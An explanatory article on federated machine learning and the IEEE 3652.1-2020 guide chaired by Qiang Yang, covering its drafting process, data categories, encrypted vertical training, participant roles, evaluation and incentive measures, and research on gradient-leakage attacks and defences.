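# Qiang Yang and the IEEE 3652.1 guide to federated machine learning

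## Federated learning, Qiang Yang and the making of the IEEE guide

IEEE 3652.1-2020, the "Guide for Architectural Framework and Application of Federated Machine Learning", describes how several owners of data can train one machine learning model together without pooling their records. IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional association that also publishes technical standards. According to its public entry for the guide (IEEE, 2021), the computer scientist Qiang Yang chaired the working group that developed it. The IEEE standards board approved the project on 5 December 2018 and the finished text on 24 September 2020, and IEEE published the guide on 19 March 2021 (IEEE, 2021).

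The guide defines federated learning, describes its categories and the situations that suit each, and covers ways to evaluate performance and the regulatory requirements that apply. IEEE sells the text, and one reseller lists the 69-page PDF at about 90 euros. The fullest free account is *An Introduction to the Federated Learning Standard* by Zhang and Mao (2021), two engineers at Auburn University, who describe the guide in their own words.

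### Training without pooling the data

In federated learning, several data owners train one shared model by exchanging model updates or other intermediate results, while the raw data stay where they are. IEEE calls this federated machine learning. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Machine Learning*, gave it a formal definition that takes ordinary pooled training as the yardstick. Suppose that N data owners hold the data sets D₁ to D_N. The conventional method merges them and trains a model on the whole, with accuracy V_SUM. In the federated method the owners train a model jointly, with accuracy V_FED, and no owner exposes its data to the others. If

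|V_FED − V_SUM| < δ

for some non-negative number δ, the federated method has what Yang and colleagues call δ-accuracy loss. With a pooled model that is right 90% of the time and a federated one that is right 88% of the time, the condition holds for any δ above 0.02. Yang and colleagues want the two accuracies to be "very close", but the definition itself does not fix how small δ must be.

The best-known way to train such a model is federated averaging, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced in 2017. A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model's predictions fit the data. One round runs as follows:

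1. A central server, the coordinator, sends the current shared model to a selection of data owners.
2. Each of them trains its copy on its own records, usually for several passes.
3. Each sends its new weights back to the coordinator and keeps the records.
4. The coordinator averages the weights, counting each owner in proportion to its number of records, and the result is the shared model for the next round.

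The averaging step has the formula

w = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

where w_k is the weight that owner k reached in local training, n_k is the number of records that owner k holds, and n is the number of records held by all the participating owners together. Take two owners and a single weight. The first has 100 records and arrives at 0.2; the second has 300 records and arrives at 0.6. The shared weight is then (100/400) × 0.2 + (300/400) × 0.6 = 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5. A plain average would give 0.4. A real model has millions of weights or more, and the coordinator does the same sum for each.

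The proportions matter because they link federated averaging to training on pooled data. The average error over all 400 records is the average of the two owners' errors, weighted by their numbers of records. The gradient, a list of numbers for how each weight should change to reduce the error, is therefore the same weighted average of the owners' gradients. If each owner takes exactly one training step from the same starting model, using all its records, federated averaging produces the same model as one step on the pooled data. In practice, owners take many steps in each round so that they can send models back and forth less often, and their copies drift apart between exchanges. The drift is worse where the owners' records differ in kind. *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving AI*, a viewpoint article in *Communications of the ACM*, warns that such differences can bias the shared model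 or make training fail.

### From phones to companies

Yang and colleagues credit Google with proposing federated learning in 2016, and describe the 2017 version as a way to update models on Android phones. Google used it to predict the next word a person would type. Zhang and Mao illustrate federated learning with a model that predicts emoji. In each round, the server picks a subset of phones, collects their updates to the model, and sends the improved model to another subset. Every phone holds the same kind of data about a different person, and one company runs the server and writes the software. The hard problems are problems of scale, such as slow connections, phones that drop out, and users with very uneven amounts of data.

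The 2019 paper gives Yang's affiliation as the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, but he also worked at WeBank, a Chinese digital bank, as did two of his three co-authors. The news site Huanqiu quotes a preface in which Zhang Bo, head of Tsinghua University's AI institute, says that Yang and his co-authors on a book about federated learning were at the bank. Yang has been at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University since 2025.

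Other companies hold useful data about a bank's customers. Yang and colleagues call these separate collections of data "isolated islands". In their example, a shop that wants to recommend products knows what its customers have bought but has no data on their purchasing power or payment habits. Competition and administrative hurdles keep such data apart, even between departments of one company. Companies usually got around this through a chain of transfers, in which one firm collected data, a second cleaned and merged them, and a third built a model for others to use.

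New privacy laws raised doubts about whether that chain was legal. The European Union began to enforce its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on 25 May 2018, and since 2017 Chinese law had required internet businesses to protect personal information when they traded data with third parties. Yang and colleagues argued that the transfers break laws such as the GDPR because users may not know what later models will do with their data. IEEE (2021) went further in the abstract of a white paper on federated learning and wrote that current rules treat many routine operations, such as merging user data from several sources to build a model, as illegal. This is too broad, because the GDPR permits such merging where a firm has a lawful basis, such as users' consent. But firms must establish that basis for each use, which is enough of a burden to make an alternative attractive.

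One of WeBank's applications is very different from training on phones. According to *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving AI*, an invoice agency and a bank jointly trained a model to judge the risk of loans to small businesses. The agency had the businesses' invoices, and the bank had their credit data. They first identified the businesses they had in common, then trained the model without showing each other their records. The article reports that the joint model did significantly better than one built on the bank's data alone, but gives no figures. Federated averaging would not work here because the two parties hold different facts about the same businesses, so they have no common set of weights to average. Yang and colleagues therefore broadened the term "federated learning" to cover all privacy-preserving methods of decentralised joint training, and sorted these methods into three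 categories by how much the parties' data overlap.

Google could set the rules of its system by itself, but two companies that train a model together have to agree on who does what, who pays whom and who checks the result. According to Zhang and Mao, the working group started on the guide because of the cost and risk of such collaborations.

### What kind of document a guide is

IEEE uses the word "standard" for a whole family of documents, which is why the guide carries the label "IEEE Std" and why Zhang and Mao call it "the federated learning standard". Within the family, IEEE's *Standards Board Operations Manual* distinguishes documents by how much they demand:

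| Type | Content | Typical verb |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Mandatory requirements | shall |
| Recommended practice | Procedures and positions that IEEE prefers | should |
| Guide | Alternative approaches to good practice, with no clear-cut recommendation | may |

The verbs come from a quick reference booklet that IEEE issued to working group chairs in 2016. Even a standard in the narrow sense is voluntary until a law, a contract or a company's own claim of conformity makes it binding, and a guide has no mandatory requirements at all. The "requirements" that Zhang and Mao say the document sets, for health applications for example, are therefore advice. In February 2021, IEEE's committee on AI standards voted to put forward a proposal for a recommended practice, which is a firmer kind of document, on privacy and security in federated learning.

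### From proposal to publication

An IEEE document begins with a project authorisation request, a form stating what the group intends to write and what type of document it will be. The standards committee that supervises work in the field submits the form, and the IEEE standards board approves or rejects it. The working group then drafts the text. Once the draft is stable, a separate group votes on it under rules in IEEE's *Standards Board Operations Manual*. No single category of interest, such as producers or users, may make up more than a third of the voters. At least 75% of them must return a ballot, and at least 75% of those who vote for or against must approve. An objection counts against the draft only if the voter explains it. The drafters must answer every comment, and they must send substantive changes and unresolved objections back to all the voters for another round. The public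 can buy the draft and comment on it for 60 days, but cannot vote. IEEE's 2016 booklet has the same 75% thresholds and one-third limit, so these rules very probably applied to Yang's group.

After the ballot, a review committee checks only whether the group followed the procedure, and the standards board makes the final decision. IEEE's *Gaining the Final Approval* explains that the voters in the ballot judge the technical content. Board approval is therefore evidence of an orderly process and broad agreement, but it does not mean that IEEE tested the guide's measures of privacy or performance. A professional editor then prepares the text for print, which may account for much of the six months between the guide's approval and its publication.

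Zhang and Mao, writing in September 2021, call the guide "ongoing" and give October 2021 as the projected date for submission to the review committee. IEEE's record, which is the better authority, shows that the board had approved the guide a year earlier. Zhang and Mao most likely relied on the original project request, which would have contained a projected date. The starting date they give for that request, 14 October 2018, fits the record well. It is 52 days before the board approved the project, and IEEE currently asks for requests at least 50 days before the last board meeting of the year.

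The guide moved from one IEEE committee to another after its text was finished. IEEE's *Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee Meeting Draft Minutes* (2021) record a unanimous vote on 22 February 2021 to take the project over from the Learning Technology Standards Committee, whose other projects included teaching software and student data. IEEE now lists the guide under the AI committee.

### What the chair could decide

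The chair of an IEEE working group runs the process but has little formal say over the content. Under IEEE's *Policies and Procedures for Artificial Intelligence Working Groups* (2021), the chair calls meetings, sets goals and deadlines, decides which work comes first, and appoints and dismisses the heads of subgroups. These powers shape what the group discusses and who prepares the drafts. But the chair may not propose motions or bias the discussion, and may vote at a meeting only when that vote could change the outcome. A chair who wants to give a technical opinion can step aside and let the vice-chair preside. Sending the draft to ballot requires two thirds of the votes cast and the consent of the supervising committee.

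The AI committee adopted these rules in February 2021, after the guide was drafted. But the rules follow an IEEE template from December 2017, under which groups can add to the chair's duties but not otherwise change them. The template is for groups in which organisations vote. IEEE also has groups in which individuals vote, and its public entry for the guide does not show which kind Yang led.

The entry also names no member besides Yang. The abstract of IEEE's white paper thanks the participants for their "tremendous dedication" but does not name them. There are signs that WeBank was involved. Lixin Fan of WeBank attended the February 2021 meeting at which the AI committee took over the project, although about ninety people from many organisations attended and Yang was not listed among them. A presentation by FATE (2021), an open-source software project for federated learning that WeBank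 staff helped to build, lists the guide among WeBank's own work on standards.

Yang's own contribution to the text is undocumented. Full minutes might not reveal it, because IEEE's template forbids attributing comments to particular people. Minutes do name those who propose motions, but a chair may not propose them. The influence of Yang's ideas can be traced, however. The three categories of federated learning that Zhang and Mao find in the guide are those that Yang and colleagues published in February 2019, two months after the board approved the project. Zhang and Mao also use the same example, a bank and an online shop in one city, though they may have taken it from the paper rather than the guide.

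## How the guide describes a federated learning system

Zhang and Mao divide the guide's architecture into data (what each party holds), users (who does which job) and functional modules (what the software must be able to do). *IEEE 3652.1-2020*, a blog post by the American National Standards Institute, gives the guide's own definition, in which federated machine learning "aims to build and use machine-learning models" from data at each owner's location "without compromising user privacy and information security". Privacy is an aim in this definition, and whether a particular system achieves it depends on its design.

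### How the data overlap

The guide assumes data come in tables. Each row is a sample, usually one person, with an ID. The columns are features, such as income or number of purchases, and one column may hold the label, the value the model should learn to predict. The three categories of federated learning depend on whether two parties' tables have people in common, features in common, or little of either.

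Yang and colleagues write I for the IDs in a table, X for its features and Y for its labels, and define the categories by comparing these between parties. The table sets their examples beside Zhang and Mao's:

| Category | Condition for two parties (Yang and colleagues) | Their example | Zhang and Mao's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | X₁ = X₂, Y₁ = Y₂, I₁ ≠ I₂ | Two regional banks | Two banks in different regions |
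| Vertical | X₁ ≠ X₂, Y₁ ≠ Y₂, I₁ = I₂ | A bank and an online retailer in one city | A bank and an online retailer in one city |
| Transfer | X₁ ≠ X₂, Y₁ ≠ Y₂, I₁ ≠ I₂ | A bank in China and an online retailer in the United States | A bank in one city and an online retailer in another |

Horizontal learning adds more people to the training data, while vertical learning adds more facts about each person. The equals signs are stricter than practice requires, since no bank and retailer have exactly the same customers. Zhang and Mao require only a considerable overlap.

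Even that may be optimistic. The survey *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (2025) compared the data that vertical algorithms assume with WikiDBs, a collection of 100,000 real-world databases, and found a significant gap. It also notes that very few vertical systems are in real use.

### A retailer and a bank

Yang, in *An Introduction to Federated Learning*, a set of slides from 2021, gives a small vertical case. A retailer has seven customers, U1 to U7, and three features for each, X1 to X3. A bank also has seven customers, U1 to U4 and U8 to U10, with two features, X4 and X5, and a yes-or-no label Y. The two companies have four customers in common. If they could pool their data on those four, they would get this table:

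| Customer | X1 (retailer) | X2 (retailer) | X3 (retailer) | X4 (bank) | X5 (bank) | Y (bank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | 9 | 80 | 600 | 6000 | 600 | No |
| U2 | 4 | 50 | 550 | 5500 | 500 | Yes |
| U3 | 2 | 35 | 520 | 7200 | 500 | Yes |
| U4 | 10 | 100 | 600 | 6000 | 600 | No |

Vertical training aims to produce the model that training on this table would give, although neither company sees the whole table. The bank could train alone on seven rows and two features. If it joins the retailer, it gets five features but keeps only four rows. Joining is worthwhile if the retailer's features help predict the label enough to make up for the lost customers. The retailer cannot train a model alone because it has no labels.

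The companies first have to find out which customers they share. They compare encrypted IDs in a procedure that reveals only the IDs that appear on both lists. Even this discloses a little information, since the bank learns that U1 to U4 shop at the retailer.

Vertical training leaves out customers U5 to U7, but the retailer may want predictions for them too, which federated transfer learning can help provide. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the parties learn a common representation, a way to turn either company's features into the same kind of numerical description. They use their shared customers to link the two sets of features. The bank's labels can then help predict labels for people who are only in the retailer's data. With few shared customers, though, the companies have little data from which to learn this link.

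### Training on encrypted numbers

*Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving AI* sets out vertical training in four steps. Call the retailer A, the bank B and the coordinator C.

1. C creates a pair of keys, a public one that encrypts and a private one that decrypts. It sends the public key to A and B.
2. A and B each do their part of the calculation on their own data, encrypt the intermediate results and exchange them.
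3. A and B each calculate their gradients in encrypted form, add a random number as a mask, and send the result to C. B also sends the encrypted loss, a measure of the model's total error.
4. C decrypts what it has received and sends it back. A and B remove their masks and update their weights.

In the third step, A and B calculate with numbers that they cannot read. Additively homomorphic encryption makes this possible. If E(u) is the encrypted form of u, then

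E(u) + E(v) = E(u + v) and n · E(u) = E(n · u)

so anyone with the encrypted numbers can add them, or multiply them by a known number, without the private key.

Yang and colleagues work through the method for linear regression, in which a prediction is a weighted sum of the features. Take one customer and one feature on each side. The retailer's feature is 2 and its weight is 0.25, so its partial score is 0.5. The bank's partial score is 0.3, and the true label is 1. The joint prediction is 0.8, which gives an error of −0.2. Apart from a constant factor, the retailer's gradient is the error times its feature, or −0.4. The retailer obtains it as follows:

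- The bank subtracts the label from its partial score and sends the retailer E(−0.7).
- The retailer adds E(0.5) to get E(−0.2), then multiplies by 2 to get E(−0.4).
- It adds a mask, say 5, and sends E(4.6) to the coordinator.
- The coordinator decrypts 4.6 and returns it. The retailer subtracts 5 and has −0.4.

With a step size of 0.1, the retailer's weight rises from 0.25 to 0.29. This raises the joint prediction from 0.8 to 0.88, closer to the label, before the bank changes its own weight.

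With more customers, the retailer adds up these products for all of them, and the guarantee of the bank's privacy depends on that sum. With a single customer, the retailer could divide −0.4 by 2 to find the error, then subtract its own score to find the bank's −0.7. Yang and colleagues therefore assume that there are far more customers than features, so that the retailer has too many unknowns to solve for. The table above does not meet that condition, because it has four customers and three retailer features.

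Yang and colleagues call this training lossless because each party receives the same gradients as it would if the two had pooled their data on the shared customers. This holds for linear regression, but many other models use functions that additive encryption does not support, so their designers substitute approximations and lose some accuracy. Encryption also slows training. Yang reports that BatchCrypt, which packs many gradient values into one encrypted number, made training 23 to 93 times faster in systems that link organisations.

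After training, the companies still need each other to use the joint model. In horizontal learning every participant ends up with the whole model, but here each company has only the weights for its own features. When the bank wants a prediction, it sends the retailer an encrypted customer ID. If the retailer finds a match, it calculates its partial score and sends it back, and the bank adds its own.

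### Who does what

Zhang and Mao list four types of user in the guide:

| Role | Supplies | Receives | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data owner | Results of local training | The updated model and payment | Collecting and maintaining its own data |
| Coordinator | Algorithms, the combined model and a payment scheme | Local results from data owners, requests from model users | Training and testing the model, calculating payments |
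| Model user | Requests and fees | Use of the model | Paying for that use |
| Auditor | Checks on the process | Not specified | Confirming that the process is correct and meets regulations and performance requirements |

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency that issues technical standards, lists auditor, coordinator and data owner among the terms the guide defines. This supports Zhang and Mao's account of three of the four roles.

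One organisation can have more than one role. In the example, both companies are data owners, and the bank is also the model user if it wants the predictions for itself. The coordinator has the most influence, because it combines the results and decides what everyone earns or pays. The guide includes an auditor to check the coordinator, but Zhang and Mao do not explain which records an auditor may inspect, who appoints it, or what happens when it finds a fault. Companies that follow the guide would need to settle these points in a contract.

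### One request through the five layers

The functional modules fall into five layers: service, operator, algorithm, infrastructure and cross-layer. ITU's *Operation requirements for federated machine learning based applications* (2024), which cites the guide, describes the operator, algorithm and infrastructure layers in more detail and shows that each relies on the one below it. Neither account follows a request from start to finish, but the modules suggest a likely route. Suppose the bank asks for a model to predict Y.

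1. The bank's request enters the service layer through the user service module. A task management module sets up the job, and a data service module helps each company manage its local data.
2. The algorithm layer contains the learning method, in this case vertical training. ITU also places the matching of customers here.
3. The algorithm calls on the operator layer for basic operations, such as combining the parties' results or adjusting the weights to reduce the error.
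4. The infrastructure layer provides the computing power and storage for these operations, and the communication links for the encrypted messages.
5. When training ends, modules in the algorithm layer evaluate the model and calculate payments. The bank then gets access to the model through the service layer.

The cross-layer runs alongside the other four layers. Its modules handle daily operation, system security, and regulation and audit, so an auditor would mostly work there.

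Zhang and Mao note that a system may include or omit individual modules. For example, two companies that settle payment by contract could leave out the payment module. This flexibility suits a guide, but it means that two systems can follow the document and still be unable to work together.

### Classes of application

The guide sorts applications by whom they serve. For each type, it describes the roles, the main activities, and the levels of privacy and security the application should reach.

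- **Business to consumer** covers telecommunications, education and connected devices. Google's next-word prediction on phones belongs here.
- **Business to business** covers finance, health and marketing. The loan-risk model that an invoice agency and a bank trained together is an example.
- **Business to government** covers government services and urban computing, which means the use of city data for planning and management. A transport authority that forecast congestion with a taxi company's journey records would fall into this class.

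The application class of a federated learning system does not determine the training method, so companies have to look at how their data overlap. *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving AI* links the consumer class to parties with the same features and the business class to parties with different ones, but its FedVision example does not fit this pattern. In FedVision, a WeBank project, several surveillance companies train a shared model to recognise objects in video, for uses such as fire detection. The method is close to federated averaging, with encrypted weights, so this is horizontal learning between businesses.

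### Trust in the coordinator

Encrypted vertical training protects the two companies only if the coordinator is honest. Yang and colleagues assume that it is honest and does not collude with either company. They assume the companies themselves are only "honest-but-curious", meaning that each follows the procedure but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives.

The masks stop the coordinator from reading the gradients, but they do not help if the coordinator and the retailer work together. In the worked example, the retailer holds E(−0.7), which contains the bank's partial score and label. If the coordinator handed over its decryption key, the retailer could read this number for every shared customer. Horizontal learning requires less trust on this point, because data owners can mask their updates so that the server learns only the combined result. The owners still depend on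 the server to combine the updates correctly.

*Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving AI* suggests that a government department could act as coordinator, or that a secure computing node such as Intel's SGX (a protected area inside a processor) could replace the coordinator. The article also allows the coordinator to be software on one data owner's premises. With the four steps above, however, that arrangement could give one company both the other's encrypted results and the key to decrypt them, so it would need further safeguards.

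In the article's peer-to-peer variant, the data owners communicate directly, without a coordinator. Yang's slides show how this can work for transfer learning between two parties. Each party creates its own keys and gives the other only the public one. The retailer can then calculate with the bank's encrypted numbers but cannot read them. The retailer masks its gradient and sends it to the bank, which decrypts the masked gradient and returns it. The bank does the same with the retailer's encrypted numbers. Because no outsider holds a key, no outsider can leak one company's data to the other.

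Even with direct exchange, someone has to set up the task and work out the payments, which the guide assigns to the coordinator. Data owners can also still act dishonestly. Yang and colleagues point out that a party can work out the other's partial score for one customer by setting all but one of its inputs to zero, though they expect the distorted results to alert the other party.

Reliability is a further reason to avoid a central server. *Centralized vs Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) describes the server as a single point of failure and a third party that everyone must trust. In the decentralised systems it examines, participants combine models with their neighbours. In a mixed form, a different, randomly chosen participant acts as the server each round. Both designs assume that everyone trains the same weights, so they suit horizontal learning better than the example of the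 retailer and the bank.

### What later accounts keep

The three data categories are still used in *Principles and Components of Federated Learning Architectures* (Al Nasim, Soshi and colleagues, 2025) and *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026). This is better evidence that the terms have become conventional than that they fit real data well. Even *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice*, which found the gap between algorithms and real databases, takes the division into horizontal and vertical learning from Yang and colleagues.

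Later authors give more attention to how the participants connect. Al Nasim and colleagues treat centralised and decentralised systems as separate architectures. They add a hierarchical form, in which intermediate servers combine some of the updates and pass on the result, and an asynchronous form, in which participants send updates whenever they are ready.

The auditor has been adopted less widely than the guide's other roles. Al Nasim and colleagues name three stakeholders, who correspond to the guide's coordinator, data owner and model user. In February 2026, IEEE approved a project for industrial equipment titled *Standard for Federated Machine Learning Systems for Trusted Joint Data Analytics*. It keeps a central coordinator and local participants and adds an intermediate service provider and a management service provider, but its public summary does not list an auditor among the core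 roles.

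## How the guide measures privacy, security, performance and incentives

The guide has four criteria for judging a federated learning system: privacy and security, model performance, computation efficiency, and economic viability. A company could use them to decide whether to join a system, and an auditor could use them to check one that is already running. Zhang and Mao describe all four, and their account matches the keywords IEEE lists for the guide. They name the quantities to measure but give no formulas, so several of the measures are open to interpretation.

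### Leakage and alteration

Privacy concerns data that get out, and security concerns data that someone changes. The guide measures each by its extent and its influence:

| | Extent | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Amount of data disclosed | Probability that someone can infer private information from the disclosed data |
| Security | Amount of data altered | Loss of model performance that the altered data cause |

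The extent of a leak and its influence can differ widely. A clinic that leaks the blood types of a thousand unnamed patients discloses a lot of data, but few readers could identify them. A single leaked record with a rare diagnosis may be enough to identify someone.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published *TechDispatch Federated Learning* (2025) with Spain's data protection agency. The paper describes two kinds of alteration. In data poisoning, an attacker feeds false records into the training. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the updates. A coordinator can look for updates that differ suspiciously from the rest, but if the data owners protect their privacy by masking their updates so that the coordinator sees only the total, it cannot tell which owner sent a strange one.

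### Accuracy, time and memory

The guide measures performance by comparing the federated model with one trained centrally on the pooled data. Zhang and Mao call the difference the model performance discrepancy and write that the federated model should do at least as well. Like the 2019 definition by Yang and colleagues, the guide sets no fixed threshold. The measure of performance, such as accuracy or image quality, depends on the application.

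Companies that cannot pool their data cannot train the central model they need for this comparison. They can run the comparison on public or artificial data, but the result may not hold for their own data. They can always compare the joint model with the one each party could train alone. Fan, Ng and colleagues (2020) did this in *Rethinking Privacy Preserving Deep Learning*, using two standard image collections divided evenly among up to 100 participants. Federated averaging improved accuracy by about 2–4% on handwritten digits and 10–40% on the harder CIFAR10 photographs.

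Computation efficiency covers time and memory. The guide divides training time by the number of training samples, and testing time by the number of test samples. A system that trains for 30 minutes on 6,000 records takes 0.3 seconds per record. Memory use is the amount of memory the data and code need. Zhang and Mao list no separate measure for the volume of data sent, although they name communication as one of the main difficulties of federated learning. A slow connection would lengthen the training time, but the time and memory figures would not show how much data was sent.

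### Five economic indices

A federation lasts only if its members want to stay in it. The guide therefore has five indices of economic viability, which Zhang and Mao describe as follows:

| Index | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Individual rationality | 0 to 1 | Weighted share of rational users who are willing to stay |
| Budget surplus margin | −∞ to 1 | Difference between money coming in and money going out |
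| Efficiency | −∞ to 10 (as printed) | Whether the arrangement is Pareto efficient, meaning that no data owner could gain without another losing |
| Data offering rate | 0 to 1 | Data owners' willingness to offer their data for training |
| Fairness | 0 to 1 | How much the payment for a unit of effective data varies between data owners |

The description of the budget surplus is an interpretation of an unclear sentence by Zhang and Mao. They contrast model users' payments with revenue from the model, though these would normally be the same money. They also do not say whether a high or low score on the fairness scale means fairer.

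The upper limit of 10 for efficiency is probably a misprint, though confirming this would require checking the text of the guide. The other four indices all have an upper limit of 1, Zhang and Mao give no reason for the exception, and a lost decimal point would turn 1.0 into 10.

Cong, Yu and colleagues (2020) define some of the same ideas exactly in *A VCG-based Fair Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning*. The guide's own definitions may differ, although one of the researchers worked at WeBank and the paper appeared a month before IEEE approved the guide. In the paper, individual rationality means that each owner's payment at least covers its costs. The budget balances if total payments do not exceed the revenue from the model. The social surplus is that revenue minus all the owners' costs.

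Suppose the retailer and the bank can earn 100 from a joint model and nothing separately. Taking part costs the retailer 20 and the bank 30, so the surplus is 50. If the coordinator pays the retailer 40 and the bank 50, each gains 20 and the coordinator keeps 10.

However, only the bank knows its own costs, and it could claim 45 instead of 30 to get a higher payment. Cong and colleagues start from the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a payment rule from economics that removes the reason to lie:

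payment = surplus with the owner − best surplus without the owner + the owner's reported cost

If the bank honestly reports its costs of 30, it receives 50 − 0 + 30 = 80. If it claims costs of 45, the apparent surplus falls to 35 and the bank still receives 35 − 0 + 45 = 80, so it gains nothing. But when both companies report honestly, the retailer receives 50 − 0 + 20 = 70 under the same rule, and the coordinator owes a total of 150 for a model that earns 100.

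Cong and colleagues add a correction that lowers the payments. They prove that it can balance the budget and still cover everyone's costs if the coordinator has accurate enough estimates of the owners' costs and data quality beforehand. Without such estimates, the coordinator may have to accept a deficit or leave some owners worse off. A federation may therefore be unable to score well on every index at once. Cong and colleagues tested their method only on hypothetical revenues and costs, so it is unknown how often real companies would face this choice.

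### Levels of protection and regulatory requirements

Zhang and Mao give one example of the guide's graded levels of privacy and security, for a health application:

- **Security level 4:** the system should successfully defend control of the model against three types of attack that the guide defines.
- **Privacy level 2:** the system should prevent malicious participants from causing privacy leaks or inferring data.

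They do not name the three attacks or describe the other levels, so readers cannot tell from the article how strict levels 4 and 2 are on their scales. The privacy level is demanding in that it covers malicious participants. The encrypted vertical training described earlier assumes that both companies follow the procedure, so a health system that used it would need more safeguards.

According to IEEE's summary, the guide describes the features of federated learning "that fulfill different regulatory requirements". IEEE gives the GDPR as an example of the rules that put pressure on companies. Zhang and Mao also say they will cover regulation, but they discuss the GDPR and Chinese law only as background. The publicly available accounts therefore do not show which feature the guide matches to which legal duty.

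In its summary, IEEE also states that the purpose of federated learning is to let companies use distributed data in a way that "does not allow any party to infer private information of other parties". This requires much more than keeping raw data with its owner.

### What an update can reveal

An update can contain enough information to reconstruct the record behind it. The simplest case is a linear layer, a basic component of neural networks. With one input x, a weight w and a bias b (a constant that the layer adds), its output is w · x + b. Let g be the rate at which the model's error changes with that output. Then

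weight gradient = g · x and bias gradient = g

so the weight gradient divided by the bias gradient is x. If a data owner trains on one record and shares a weight gradient of 0.6 and a bias gradient of 0.2, anyone who sees them can calculate 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, which is the private input. A record with many inputs has a weight for each, and the same division recovers them all.

Sending new weights instead of gradients does not prevent this, because the coordinator has the old weights and can subtract them. After one training step with a step size of 0.1, the weight has fallen by 0.06 and the bias by 0.02, so the ratio of the two changes is still 3.

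Training on several records at once makes the division harder to use. If a second record with an input of 1 and a bias gradient of 0.6 is added, the weight gradients sum to 1.2 and the bias gradients to 0.8. Their ratio is 1.5, which matches neither record's input. Fan and colleagues, who derive the same relation for whole layers, also warn that the division is unstable when the bias gradient is close to zero.

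Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, used a search instead:

1. The attacker makes up a random input and label.
2. The attacker runs them through the shared model and calculates their gradient, ∇W′.
3. The attacker adjusts the input and label to reduce ‖∇W′ − ∇W‖², the squared distance to the real gradient ∇W.
4. The attacker repeats the calculation and adjustment until the two gradients nearly match.

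The search recovered almost exact copies of images from four collections, including photographs of faces. With a language model, it reconstructed sentences from a conference website nearly word for word after 30 rounds.

Zhu and colleagues tested the attack under conditions that favoured the attacker. They write that it can happen at any time during training, but all their experiments used untrained models with random weights. They also altered the image network to suit the search. Larger batches of records took more rounds to recover.

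They then tested defences on CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes:

| Change to the gradients | Model accuracy | Stops the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | No |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.0001 | 75.6% | No |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.001 | 73.3% | No |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.01 | 45.3% | Yes |
| Rounding to 8-bit integers | 53.7% | Yes |

The noise that stopped the attack also reduced the model's accuracy by 31 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues had better results with pruning, which sets the smallest entries of the gradient to zero. They reported that pruning more than 20% of the entries stopped the attack.

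### Encryption and secret layers

Yang and his colleagues at WeBank had two defenses against such attacks. One was encryption, which they already used in vertical training. An outsider who sees only encrypted gradients can't divide them or compare them with made-up ones. Fan and colleagues, who include Yang, agree that encryption protects strongly but object to its overhead, citing a system in which it raised communication two- to threefold.

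Encryption also doesn't hide the result from those who receive it. In the earlier example of federated averaging, the first owner held 100 of the 400 records, sent a weight of 0.2 and got back a shared weight of 0.5. If it knows how many records each owner held, it can calculate (0.5 − 0.25 × 0.2) / 0.75 = 0.6, the weight the second owner sent. With many owners, each can learn only the combined contribution of the others.

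Fan and colleagues proposed the other defence, the secret polarization network, as a less demanding option. Each participant adds private layers to the model and trains them on a second task, matching each class of images to a random binary code. The gradients of the two tasks mix before the participant shares them. An attacker who does not know the private layers cannot calculate a matching gradient in step 2 of the search.

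Fan and colleagues scored each defence by multiplying the model's accuracy by the error in the attacker's reconstruction, then averaging over several settings. A higher score is better. For single CIFAR10 images, their own defence, the secret layers, scored 0.69, against 0.57 for added noise and 0.55 to 0.57 for sharing only part of the gradient. Unlike Zhu and colleagues, they conclude that sharing fewer gradient entries still leaves data vulnerable. The secret layers were weaker at hiding an image's label, scoring 0.24, although the alternatives scored 0.00.

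They overstate the protection by calling it "theoretically guaranteed". Their theorem shows that an attacker can reconstruct the data within a certain error if the disturbance to the gradients is small, but not that every attack fails if the disturbance is large.

Dividing the linear layer's weight gradient by its bias gradient is a counterexample. The secret task trains on the same record, so it adds x times as much to the weight gradient as to the bias gradient, where x is the input. With an input of 3, it might raise the bias gradient from 0.2 to 0.7 and the weight gradient from 0.6 to 2.1. The participant shares the new values, and their ratio is still 3. This works for a single record and a first layer that is linear with a bias. Many image networks start with a different kind of layer, and the secret layers may still help there.

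### Attacks under realistic conditions

Later work suggests that the 2019 search threatens well-built image systems less than it first appeared to. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested it on image classification and object detection. They found that the search worked less well on models closer to those in real use. They judge reconstruction "improbable" in modern configurations tuned for performance, even when the update comes from a single image.

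Three of the five authors worked at Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software and so has an interest in this result. The finding is limited to images and to a server that follows the procedure, and it does not cover the malicious participants in the guide's privacy level 2.

Attackers have moved on to other targets. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks that recover large batches, combine leaks from several rounds of training, or extract text from the gradients of language models. It concludes that keeping data local does not by itself ensure privacy. The two papers are compatible because an attack that is impractical against one kind of system can work against another, so a bank that trains on tables or text cannot rely on results for photographs.

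### Whether updates and models are personal data

Data protection law applies to updates and models if they contain information about identifiable people. According to the EDPS paper, companies should not assume that either is anonymous. The controller, the organisation legally responsible for the data, must assess each case. For updates, the test is whether someone could extract information about a person whose data went into the training.

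According to the paper, reconstructing training data from updates will probably be difficult and in most cases may be impossible. It describes sharing updates as less risky than sharing the data themselves. But it also states that local models are more likely to reveal their training data soon after local training begins, and that an attacker can learn more by watching how the models change. The controller should determine the risk of reconstruction when it first designs the system, and it needs safeguards if reconstruction is possible.

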